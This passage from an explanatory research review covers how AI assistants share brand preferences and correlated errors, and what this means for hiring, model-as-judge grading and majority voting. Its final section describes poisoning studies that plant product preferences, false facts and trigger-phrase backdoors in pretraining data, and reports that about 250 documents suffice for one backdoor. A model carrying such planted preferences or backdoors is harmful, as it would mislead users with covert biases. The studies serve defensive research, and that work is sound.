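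The same change appeared in 55% to 74% of the categories for each of the 12 companies with at least three models in the study. The one clear difference between companies was that Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. By contrast, Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

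### Lists that change and favourites that don't

A well-known test from early 2026 seems to contradict these findings. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a market research firm, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks how AI products present brands, repeatedly asked assistants for brand recommendations. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI search features had less than a 1% chance of giving the same list twice. The same list in the same order appeared less than 0.1% of the time. Anthropic's Claude was slightly more likely to repeat a list but even less likely to repeat its order, according to MediaPost. This research hasn't been peer reviewed either, according to Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools*.

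An assistant can have very stable favourites and still almost never repeat a list. Suppose it chooses from ten shoe makers. It includes Brands A, B and C in 90% of its lists and each of the other seven in 40%, and it decides on each brand independently. Two lists are identical only if they agree about all ten. For each favourite, the chance of this is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and for each of the others it is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52. The chance that the whole list matches is

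$$0.82^3 \times 0.52^7 \approx 0.006$$

The chance that two lists name the same brands is about one in 175, and the chance that they also match in order is even lower. Yet Brand B will appear in about 90 of every 100 lists. If a second company's assistant had the same probabilities, the two assistants would give identical lists just as rarely. We therefore can't tell from the SparkToro result whether different companies' assistants share favourites.

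Fishkin and O'Donnell similarly found that how often a brand appeared across many queries was more consistent than its position in the list. Search Engine Land summarised their view of rankings as "so unstable they're effectively meaningless".

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, therefore treat a recommendation as a probability to estimate from many runs. Their first measure is the share of lists in which a brand appears among the first *k* names. The second also takes position into account:

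$$\text{MRR}_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_{bj}}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs and *r*ᵦⱼ is the position of brand *b* in list *j*. A list that omits the brand contributes zero. If Brand B is first in three of ten lists, third in six and missing from one, it appears in 90% of lists and scores 0.5.

Żatuchin's results suggest that such frequencies can stay stable for months. He put 250 questions about business software, consulting, payments, online retail and health technology to three systems, five times each, in February 2026 and again in September. For the 50 brands he tracked, the rank correlation between the two months' frequencies was 0.994. Some of this stability comes from the setup. He used a low temperature of 0.3, and the brands ranged from Deloitte, which appeared in about three quarters of the consulting answers, to companies that the systems rarely mentioned. Brands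 with such different frequencies are less likely to change order. Even so, the favourites didn't change between the two months.

Most of these studies, like Collier's, used APIs. Fishkin listed whether APIs behave like real users among the questions that still need an answer.

### Well-known brands and unknown ones

If assistants favour brands that are already popular, they would all push buyers toward the same market leaders. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 shopping questions in Italian, about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for its name on Google. Without web search, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100. That advantage is large in relative terms,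 because the least popular fifth of the brands appeared in fewer than 1% of answers.

Malthouse and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also without web search, for products such as cordless drills, cat food and hiking jackets. A brand's prominence in the answers was associated with online conversation and search interest. They found little sign that prominence followed conventional popularity, and the models often left out established brands.

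The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by search interest, so part of the disagreement is about what "popularity" means. They also counted only brands that at least one system mentioned five or more times, which leaves out any large company the systems ignored. Malthouse and colleagues took most of their list of competitors from market data in advance, so they could see which ones were missing. Parikh's finding that models moved from Nike to Brooks doesn't contradict the Italian result either, because Brooks is a specialist compared with Nike but famous compared with most of the 1,176 brands in the Italian study.

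None of this shows whether models favor famous brands for their names or for better products. To test this, Monaco and colleagues gave four models (the three systems, without search, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2) five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page's average rank was 3.21 under its real brand and worse, 3.65, under an invented one. All four models preferred the real name, so all four put new brands at a disadvantage. But replacing a less popular real brand with a more popular one made no significant difference. The ranking seemed to depend on whether the models recognized the company at all.

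Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that known brands dominated almost completely when the products were otherwise identical, but lost their advantage with any difference in quality. In the Italian experiment, the real name still helped when the five pages described different products, but by less than half a position. Both results suggest that familiarity works mainly as a tiebreaker. It could still decide many purchases, since competing products are often hard to tell apart.

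Openly released models from the United States, Europe and China also tended to rank domestic brands higher in a 2026 audit cited by Monaco and colleagues, though stating the user's location could change the ranking. Brand preferences may therefore differ more by country than answers to the value questionnaires did.

### Answers from memory and answers from a web search

So far, most of the recommendations have come from what the models learned in training. Many assistants can also search the web before they answer, which gives them another way to agree. Suppose two companies' assistants search for beginner running shoes, and the top result for both is the same review, which ranks Brand B first. Both will probably recommend Brand B, even if neither model had any preference after training. If the reviewer switches to Brand C next week, both assistants may switch as well.

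A preference learned in training stays until the company updates the model, whatever anyone publishes in the meantime. To plant one, somebody would have to get text into the training data, whereas planting a preference that comes from search would only require getting text into the search results. Comparing a model's answers with search switched on and off helps to tell the two apart.

Żatuchin's study allows a rough comparison of systems with and without web search. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered from memory, while Perplexity's sonar-pro searched the web every time. For each question, he recorded which of the industry's ten sampled brands each system named most often. All three had the same top brand on 57.2% of the questions in February and 60.8% in September. In February, the two systems without search agreed with each other on 74% of the questions, and each agreed with Perplexity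 on about 64%.

If each system had named its usual favourites regardless of the question, all three would have agreed only 5.9% of the time. This is a very low baseline, because a payment processor and a banking app call for different companies, and three human experts would also take that into account. Some of the agreement above 5.9% therefore comes from the systems matching their answers to the question, just as some shared errors come from hard questions.

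Technical mistakes can also distort the counts. An earlier version of the study counted the letters "ey" in words such as "they" and "key" as mentions of the consulting firm EY. Correcting this reduced EY's count from 2,912 answers to 437, and all the corrections together raised the February agreement from 41.6% to 57.2%. Żatuchin, who is also affiliated with Rankfor.AI, describes the checks on the new counting method as provisional.

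His figures fit the idea that memory is a source of agreement between different companies' models. The brands named by the system with search also changed more between February and September. Its brands in the two months had an overlap of 0.67, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the other two systems, as one would expect if its answers followed changes on the web. But only one system had search, it came from a different company, and its answers became much shorter in September, so the difference might have had some other cause.

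Monaco and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running each of their three systems with search on and off. The tilt toward popular brands was practically the same. A tenfold increase in Google searches for a brand was associated with 0.89 more mentions per 100 answers with search on and 0.87 more with it off. Searching did affect which brands appeared, since answers that came from more similar search queries mentioned more similar brands, but it didn't shift the balance toward less popular ones.

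One reason is that models don't always use search when they have it. In the same study, GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of its answers but Gemini in only 44%. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search for his 42 brand questions, but the model never used it. Even so, in 25 of the 26 categories where the models as a group moved away from the usual first-named brand, Claude did too, and it kept the group's brand in 14 of the other 16.

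A model's memory can also influence its search. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it has any results. For travel questions, 45% of the most popular brands in its answers were already named in its first round of searches, compared with 7% of the least popular. Monaco and colleagues found that 95.5% of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned appeared in at least one page it had found. But searching for a company by name will naturally find pages about it, so a source that supports a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation came from that source.

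*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on 215 commercial questions with live search. It measured the overlap between two lists of recommendations by dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.35 between the two companies' models, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 when the same model answered the same question again. For lists of five brands, that is two to three shared brands between companies and three to four between one model's repeated answers. A user who consults both companies' assistants will therefore see more variety than one who asks the same assistant twice.

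Anthropic's models also seem to rely less on search and more on memory than OpenAI's models do. Between 43% and 52% of the brands that Anthropic's models recommended appeared in neither their queries nor the recorded search results, compared with 8% to 29% for OpenAI's models. But the researchers didn't record the full text of the pages, which may have mentioned some of these brands.

Jack and colleagues, who work at Unusual, a vendor in this market, put more weight on what the two companies' assistants leave out. They looked at 7,763 pairs of a question and a relevant brand that neither company's assistant recommended. In 95.1% of them, the brand failed at the same stage for both companies: it never came up, it came up in the search but not in the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it. The researchers connect this to Bommasani and colleagues' hypothesis that systems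 with shared components will reject the same candidates.

The 95.1% agreement rate is weak support for this. With each company's assistant, 96% to 97% of the brands never came up, so two unrelated systems with the same proportions would match 93% of the time. In the 450 cases where a brand came up with at least one assistant, it reached the same stage with both only 14.9% of the time. Agreement rose from 81% for category leaders to 99.6% for small regional brands, but the more obscure a brand is, the more likely it is that neither assistant will find it.

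## What happens when many institutions rely on models that err together

A brand that no assistant recommends loses some customers, but a job applicant has more to lose if every employer they apply to uses the same screening software, or different models that make similar mistakes. The employers may lose too, because they all overlook the same good candidates. Most research on these effects uses mathematical models and simulations, though one large study uses real hiring records.

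### When a better algorithm leaves every employer worse off

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

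Suppose one candidate, Dana, is much better than the others, who are all about equally good. A recruiter recognises this 70% of the time and otherwise puts Dana last. The algorithm recognises it 85% of the time and otherwise also puts Dana last. The two firms' recruiters make their mistakes independently. A firm's chance of hiring Dana is then:

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
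|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

The algorithm gives a firm a better chance of hiring Dana whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, down from 45.5% when both used recruiters. Two recruiters both overlook Dana 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The shared algorithm overlooks Dana 15% of the time, and then neither firm makes the hire.

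Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate human recruiters are, there is always a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would both adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off, provided two conditions hold. The first, "preference for the first position", is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. A firm that hires second then does better with its own independent ranking than with the runner-up on its rival's list. The second, "preference for weaker competition", is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

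The problem arises only if the algorithm is better than the recruiters, but not by too much. In the example, it has to recognise Dana between about 82% and 91% of the time. Below 82%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its own recruiter. Above 91%, sharing the algorithm is better for both firms.

Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They can fail with 15 candidates and occasional very large errors. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, a firm hiring second does equally well whether it uses its rival's ranking or an independent one of the same accuracy.

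The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's expected benefit falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work showing that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total is at least half of the best possible and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person contributes, a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into a loss.

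Firms can also reduce the damage by using the algorithm's ranking strategically instead of following it blindly. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that this can greatly improve welfare. For example, a firm might approach a good candidate further down the list whom its rivals are unlikely to pursue.

The argument also assumes that recruiters make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan consider this implausible because hiring managers at different firms share biases, such as underrating candidates with a foreign accent. If the two recruiters in the example always made the same mistake, at least one firm would hire Dana only 70% of the time, and the shared algorithm would be an improvement.

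A shared algorithm can use as much information as separate ones. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an average of many independent estimates hired the best people. Firms that each used their own estimate did nearly as well, and firms that shared one estimate did worst. Combining estimates may be too expensive in practice, because somebody still has to collect the separate information.

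### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Systemic exclusion is outcome homogenization in hiring: every employer rejects the same applicant. If *n* firms each interview a fraction *p* of applicants and choose them independently and at random, the expected share of applicants with no interview is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 20 firms each interview a quarter of the applicants and choose independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them is 0.75 to the twentieth power, or about 0.3%. Of 1,000 applicants, about three would get no interview. If all 20 firms followed the same ranking, they would interview the same 250 people and reject the other 750.

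Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with their 60 resumes and 20 language models. Each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The rate was somewhat higher when all firms used models from one company, or when each used a recent model from one of the five companies. Both increases were small compared with the effect of every firm using the same model.

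Shared mistakes explain only part of the gap between 20% and 0.3%. All the firms in a simulated market were filling the same job, and 0.3% is the rate expected if they ignored whether an applicant could do it. If a fifth of the applicants plainly lacked the qualifications, careful and fully independent recruiters would also reject them at every firm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable for this reason. As with hard exam questions, the size of the excess depends on the null model.

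Some evidence comes from real applicants, though the software was not a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, and a model for each position then recommended them or not. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because employers rarely consider such applicants further.

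Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, compared with about 0.02% under the same assumption. These baselines are rough because some positions reject more people than others. When the researchers used each position's own rejection rate instead, they still found more people rejected from every position they applied to than expected, whatever the number of applications.

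Part of the cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect every application in that period. Applying more widely would help, since every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models when the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. But in a simulation where people applied only to positions similar to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

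The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate of systemic rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. They suggest the excess may be specific to hiring through a single vendor. But the earlier experiment deliberately made its applicants equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about who was weak. Real applicants differ, so some would do badly everywhere even if every employer used different software.

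### Interviews and jobs

When employers share an algorithm, more applicants can go without interviews even though the same number of people find work. Suppose 20 firms with one vacancy each choose from 100 applicants. If they all interview the same 25 people, 75 applicants get no interview. If each firm chooses its 25 independently, almost everyone gets one. Either way, 20 of the 100 applicants get jobs.

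*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large job market in which firms estimate each applicant's true value with some error. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant, and under polyculture each firm makes its own. A firm offers a job to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle at the level that exactly fills the vacancies. With a shared estimate, each applicant has one chance to exceed the cutoff instead of many, so the cutoff has to be lower to fill the same number of jobs.

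Under monoculture, an applicant who qualifies for a job at one firm qualifies at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Under polyculture, a person may get an offer only from their ninth choice. Successful applicants are therefore better off on average under monoculture.

Firms do worse under monoculture, where they all share one estimate of each applicant, and so do some strong applicants. When firms make independent estimates, an applicant's prospects depend on their highest score across all the firms. With many firms, these highest scores sort applicants almost perfectly, so nearly all the jobs go to the best people. With a shared estimate, one unlucky score can leave a strong applicant without a job. The sorting effect depends on very large errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later result by Peng and Garg showing that if extreme errors are common enough,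 hiring with many independent estimates becomes no better than a lottery.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms that hired one person each. Applicants who got jobs were most satisfied with them when every firm used the same language model, and least satisfied when firms chose at random. Using the same model also reduced the advantage of people who could send more applications. When firms chose at random, people who applied to all 30 were about seven times as likely to find work as those who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

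Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models, judged by how well they hired the applicants human raters had scored highest. The latest models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but in this experiment their accuracy outweighed their lower diversity.

Some critics of monoculture think that interviews matter in themselves. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that someone has a chance at a job only if a human considers their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They concede that an interview can give a person practice and confidence, but argue that who gets the jobs matters most.

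The assumption of a fixed number of places fits colleges and firms that must fill their vacancies better than it fits lending, because a bank that turns down one borrower doesn't have to lend to another. If several banks' models wrongly reject the same person, the banks may have no unfilled places that would force them to lower their standards.

Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that monoculture can prevent people from learning. In their simulation, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, each taking the one with the better average result so far. If everyone sees the same record, people may stop trying the better option after an early run of bad luck. Separate groups with their own records were less likely to end up wrong about which option was better. Similarly, if all assistants stopped recommending Brand C's shoes after a few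 bad reviews, too few people might ever buy them to correct the mistake.

### When models grade other models

Developers often have one model grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested using the judge's own answers as the answer key. Such a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it gave the same one, and marks a right answer wrong if its own answer was wrong.

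Suppose a judge answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and grades a weaker and a stronger model. Their overlaps with the judge might look like this:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 950 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 680 | 890 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 48 | 24 |
| Score from the judge | 72.8% | 91.4% |
| True score | 70% | 95% |

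Out of 1,000 points, the weaker model gains 48 for mistakes the judge shares and loses 20 for correct answers the judge marks wrong. The stronger model gains 24 and loses 60. The judge still ranks them correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 25 percentage points to 18.6.

On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that language models acting as judges scored models weaker than themselves too high, especially those from the same company, and stronger models too low. A developer that used such a judge to track progress could underestimate its best model.

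Goel and colleagues studied a more common arrangement, in which the judge reads a written answer and decides whether it is correct without an answer key. They had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 questions and used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to the judge. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

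Judges also favoured similar models from other families. The correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble a capable judge and deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was still statistically significant for each.

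Leaderboards that use a model as a judge often leave that model out of the ranking so that it can't favour itself. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough, because other models that resemble the judge still benefit. A planted preference for Brand B could have the same effect if the judge and a ranked model shared it, since the judge might not mark down an answer that recommends Brand B.

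### A vote among three models

Taking the majority answer from several models can avoid one model's mistakes, but how well this works depends on which mistakes the models share. Suppose three models each answer 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. The majority is wrong whenever at least two of them are wrong.

| How the mistakes overlap | Questions the majority gets wrong | Accuracy of the majority |
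|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 104 | 89.6% |
| All three miss the same 100 questions, and their other mistakes are independent | about 131 | 86.9% |
| All three make exactly the same mistakes | 200 | 80% |
| Exactly two models share every mistake | 300 | 70% |

If the models made independent mistakes, all three would be wrong on 8 questions (0.2³) and exactly two would be wrong on 96 (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), so a majority vote would remove nearly half of the errors.

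If all three models miss the same 100 questions, perhaps because they learned the same false claims, no vote can correct those answers. Adding more models of the same kind would help with the other questions, but accuracy could never rise above 90%.

The last row shows that a majority vote can make more mistakes than any single model. Models 1 and 2 both get one set of 100 questions wrong, models 1 and 3 get another 100 wrong, and models 2 and 3 get a third 100 wrong. Each model makes 200 mistakes, but the majority makes 300. The correlation between any two models' errors is lower here (about 0.38) than when all three share 100 mistakes (about 0.44), so pairwise correlations alone can't predict how well a vote will do.

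When models vote on questions with more than two options, shared failures do less damage if the models choose different wrong answers, because no wrong answer then gets a majority. The results of voting therefore depend on how often the models choose the same wrong answer, as well as how often they fail together.

Even an unlimited number of voters can't remove errors that come from a common cause. Two 2026 papers, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), derive how many errors remain. They assume that whether a model errs depends on the sum of a factor common to all models and a random part of its own. If each model has accuracy *p*, and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from the common factor, the error rate of a very large majority approaches

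$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Φ is the same bell-curve function as in item response theory, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For models with 80% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84. *State-dependent error correlations* estimates that *ρ* ranges from about 0.24 to 0.85 for openly released models from different families. A vote among very many models reduces the error rate from 20% to about 4% when *ρ* is 0.24, but only to 18% when *ρ* is 0.85.

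Majority voting can improve accuracy slightly even when the voters are closely related. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at city council meetings by prompting one model in three ways. The three prompts were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

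Combining models from different companies doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 such items, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the majority did worse than the best model. The average correlation between two models' errors on the original 1,000 items was 0.39. By the earlier formula for the effective number of forecasters, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

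The answer key was the majority answer of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli allowed for this by sorting the items into three groups by how much people disagreed. Independent models with the same error rates in each group would still have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. This correction may be incomplete, because the items that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models.

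Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate models and combining the votes in other ways, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9% of them, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

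## Experiments on where shared preferences come from and whether planted ones pass on

Outsiders can't tell why nine models make the same mistakes by studying the finished models, because the companies disclose too little about training. Researchers therefore train their own models and change one thing at a time. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and many of the tests use metaphors or favourite animals instead of products.

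### Training on the same data

Bommasani and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis in 2022 with simple prediction programs. Their datasets included 1,000 German credit contracts and data from a US Census survey. For each dataset, they trained programs for two or three tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job and whether the same person has health insurance. They trained the programs either all on the same examples or each on its own random sample of the dataset. They then calculated *H*, their ratio of actual to expected joint failures, counting each wrong prediction about a person as a failure.

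Training models on shared examples generally raised *H* across three datasets and four kinds of model. Error rates were nearly identical with and without shared examples, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The difference shrank as the samples grew. Models learn much the same things from two large samples of the same source, even if the samples have no examples in common, so two companies that crawl the web separately could still end up with similar models.

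Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained programs to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, starting some from CLIP, a general image model, and others from random numbers. The hypothesis predicted that the programs built on CLIP would fail on the same photographs more often, but those that started from random numbers did. The researchers suspect that these had all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training made such quirks matter less.

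Programs built on CLIP that left its weights unchanged and only added a final classifier shared more failures than programs that retrained all the weights. In a similar experiment with text, which compared groups instead of individuals, adjusting less than 0.1% of the weights reduced the overlap in failures about as much as retraining all of them. Two assistants built on the same base model may therefore differ noticeably after light retraining, and the share of weights they have in common is a poor guide to how alike they are.

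### Which stage of training settles the favourite

Fortier and colleagues looked for the training stage at which a language model's answers become repetitive. They used Tülu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. After each stage of post-training, they gave every model 100 open-ended requests from the Hivemind study, 50 times each, and measured how similar its answers were.

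The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, with an average similarity above 0.7 for most requests. Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning raised the average only slightly. Largely the same requests drew the most repetitive answers from one stage to the next.

A similarity of 0.7 isn't remarkable in itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same level between different ideas. The two studies' scores may not be exactly comparable, though. The comparison between stages is more reliable because Fortier and colleagues used the same measure throughout, but it shows only how much one model repeats itself, not whether two companies' models agree.

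Supervised fine-tuning could have created the repetition or exposed a habit from pretraining. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model to answer in the form "X is a Y". None of them was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the researchers expected for those topics.

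The model still had a clear favourite image for every topic except hope, where its answers varied more. Since the added metaphors didn't contain these images, the favourites probably came from pretraining.

The researchers then tried to change the model's favourite metaphors by adding one metaphor per topic to the fine-tuning data. In separate runs, they added the metaphor the model already used most, second most or sixth most, or a food metaphor it never used, such as time as a sandwich. After they added the most common metaphor, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. The sixth most common appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt the food metaphors and kept using its old favourites. After training on time as a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

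In a further test with time metaphors, fine-tuning on one example was enough to establish a plausible image, while an implausible one took five to seven copies of its example. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. This test suggests the weaker conclusion that introducing one takes more examples.

The fine-tuning set had only 985 examples, and the model saw the added one up to 15 times during training. The researchers then tested the model with the same request that the added example had answered. A single example would probably have less influence in commercial fine-tuning, where the datasets are far larger.

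If products behave like metaphors, a planted preference will take hold most easily when it agrees with what the model already favours. Suppose a base model names Brand B 60% of the time and Brand F hardly ever appeared in its training data. One sample answer recommending Brand B might lead the model to recommend it almost every time, while one recommending Brand F might change nothing until the data repeated it. A planted preference for Brand B would also be harder to notice, because people would expect the model to recommend it anyway.

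Metaphors are an imperfect substitute for products, though. A model may be less likely to adopt "Time is a sandwich" because the sentence is odd. It might adopt "Beginners should try Brand F" more easily, since that is an ordinary sentence about an unfamiliar name. Product advice also draws on prices and reviews, which have no equivalent in a metaphor. The fine-tuning experiments covered only five topics and one base model.

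### Favourites before any post-training

If pretraining settles the favourites, base models should already have them. Fortier and colleagues checked this in base models from three developers, asking each for 100 metaphors per topic. When the request was simply a sentence to complete, the answers varied, and time was like a rubber band or a worm. When the prompt opened with a cheerful phrase of the kind assistants use, one image usually became much more common than the rest:

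| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The models had the same favourite for doubt and for language, although three organisations had pretrained them separately. They chose different words with a common theme for hope, and their choices for nostalgia had little in common. Pretraining can thus produce the same favourite in unrelated models, but doesn't always.

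Later training can also change which image a model uses most. The base models from OLMo and Qwen preferred the thief, but the river dominated the released models' answers that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled. Fortier and colleagues found that Llama's most common image for a topic sometimes differed between the base model, their fine-tuned version and Meta's assistant. When they put nature-themed examples in the prompt, the base model shifted toward images such as mist and seeds. They suggest that a base model has several candidate images for a topic, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data brings out one of them.

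It's less clear how pretraining produces these candidates. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that an image's frequency in the pretraining text couldn't by itself predict which image the model would favour. How often web pages recommend Brand B may therefore poorly predict what an assistant recommends.

Political leanings also seem to exist before post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the political skew of the training text correlates strongly with the stance of most base models. This correlation doesn't establish that the text caused the stance. To test that, researchers have to add text to a training set and compare the resulting model with one trained without it.

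### Preferences planted in pretraining text

Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberately planting such text in training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was planted text. Some of that text favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, and some made false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas. Neither kind needed a trigger phrase.

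The researchers then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on clean data. To test for the preference, they took a sentence that praised HP over Epson, swapped the names, and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. None of the test questions appeared in the planted text. For both products and facts, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did.

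Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared, but this had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived post-training even when the planted share was only 0.001%. They tested preferences only at 0.1%, so the lower figure doesn't apply to those.

The test also detects leanings that a user might never notice. It records which of two sentences is more probable, but not by how much. A model could favour HP over Epson in this comparison and still recommend a Canon printer to someone who asks an open question.

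A dose of 0.1% is also very large for a commercial model, amounting to ten billion tokens in a training set of ten trillion. If planted text had to make up a fixed share of the data to work, the largest models would be well protected by the size of their training sets.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such protection against one kind of backdoor. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving each 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

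The result may not carry over to preferences. A trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so nothing else in the training set teaches the model to respond to it differently. A planted recommendation for running shoes is mixed in with everything else people write about them. If the training text contained 100,000 such recommendations and 20,000 were for Brand C, another 250 for Brand C would raise its share from 20% to about 20.2%. By this reasoning, the number needed to shift a preference would grow with the amount of ordinary text on the subject, but Souly and colleagues didn't test preferences.

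A separate experiment did test whether a backdoor fades. The researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean text, though they had too few cases to say why.

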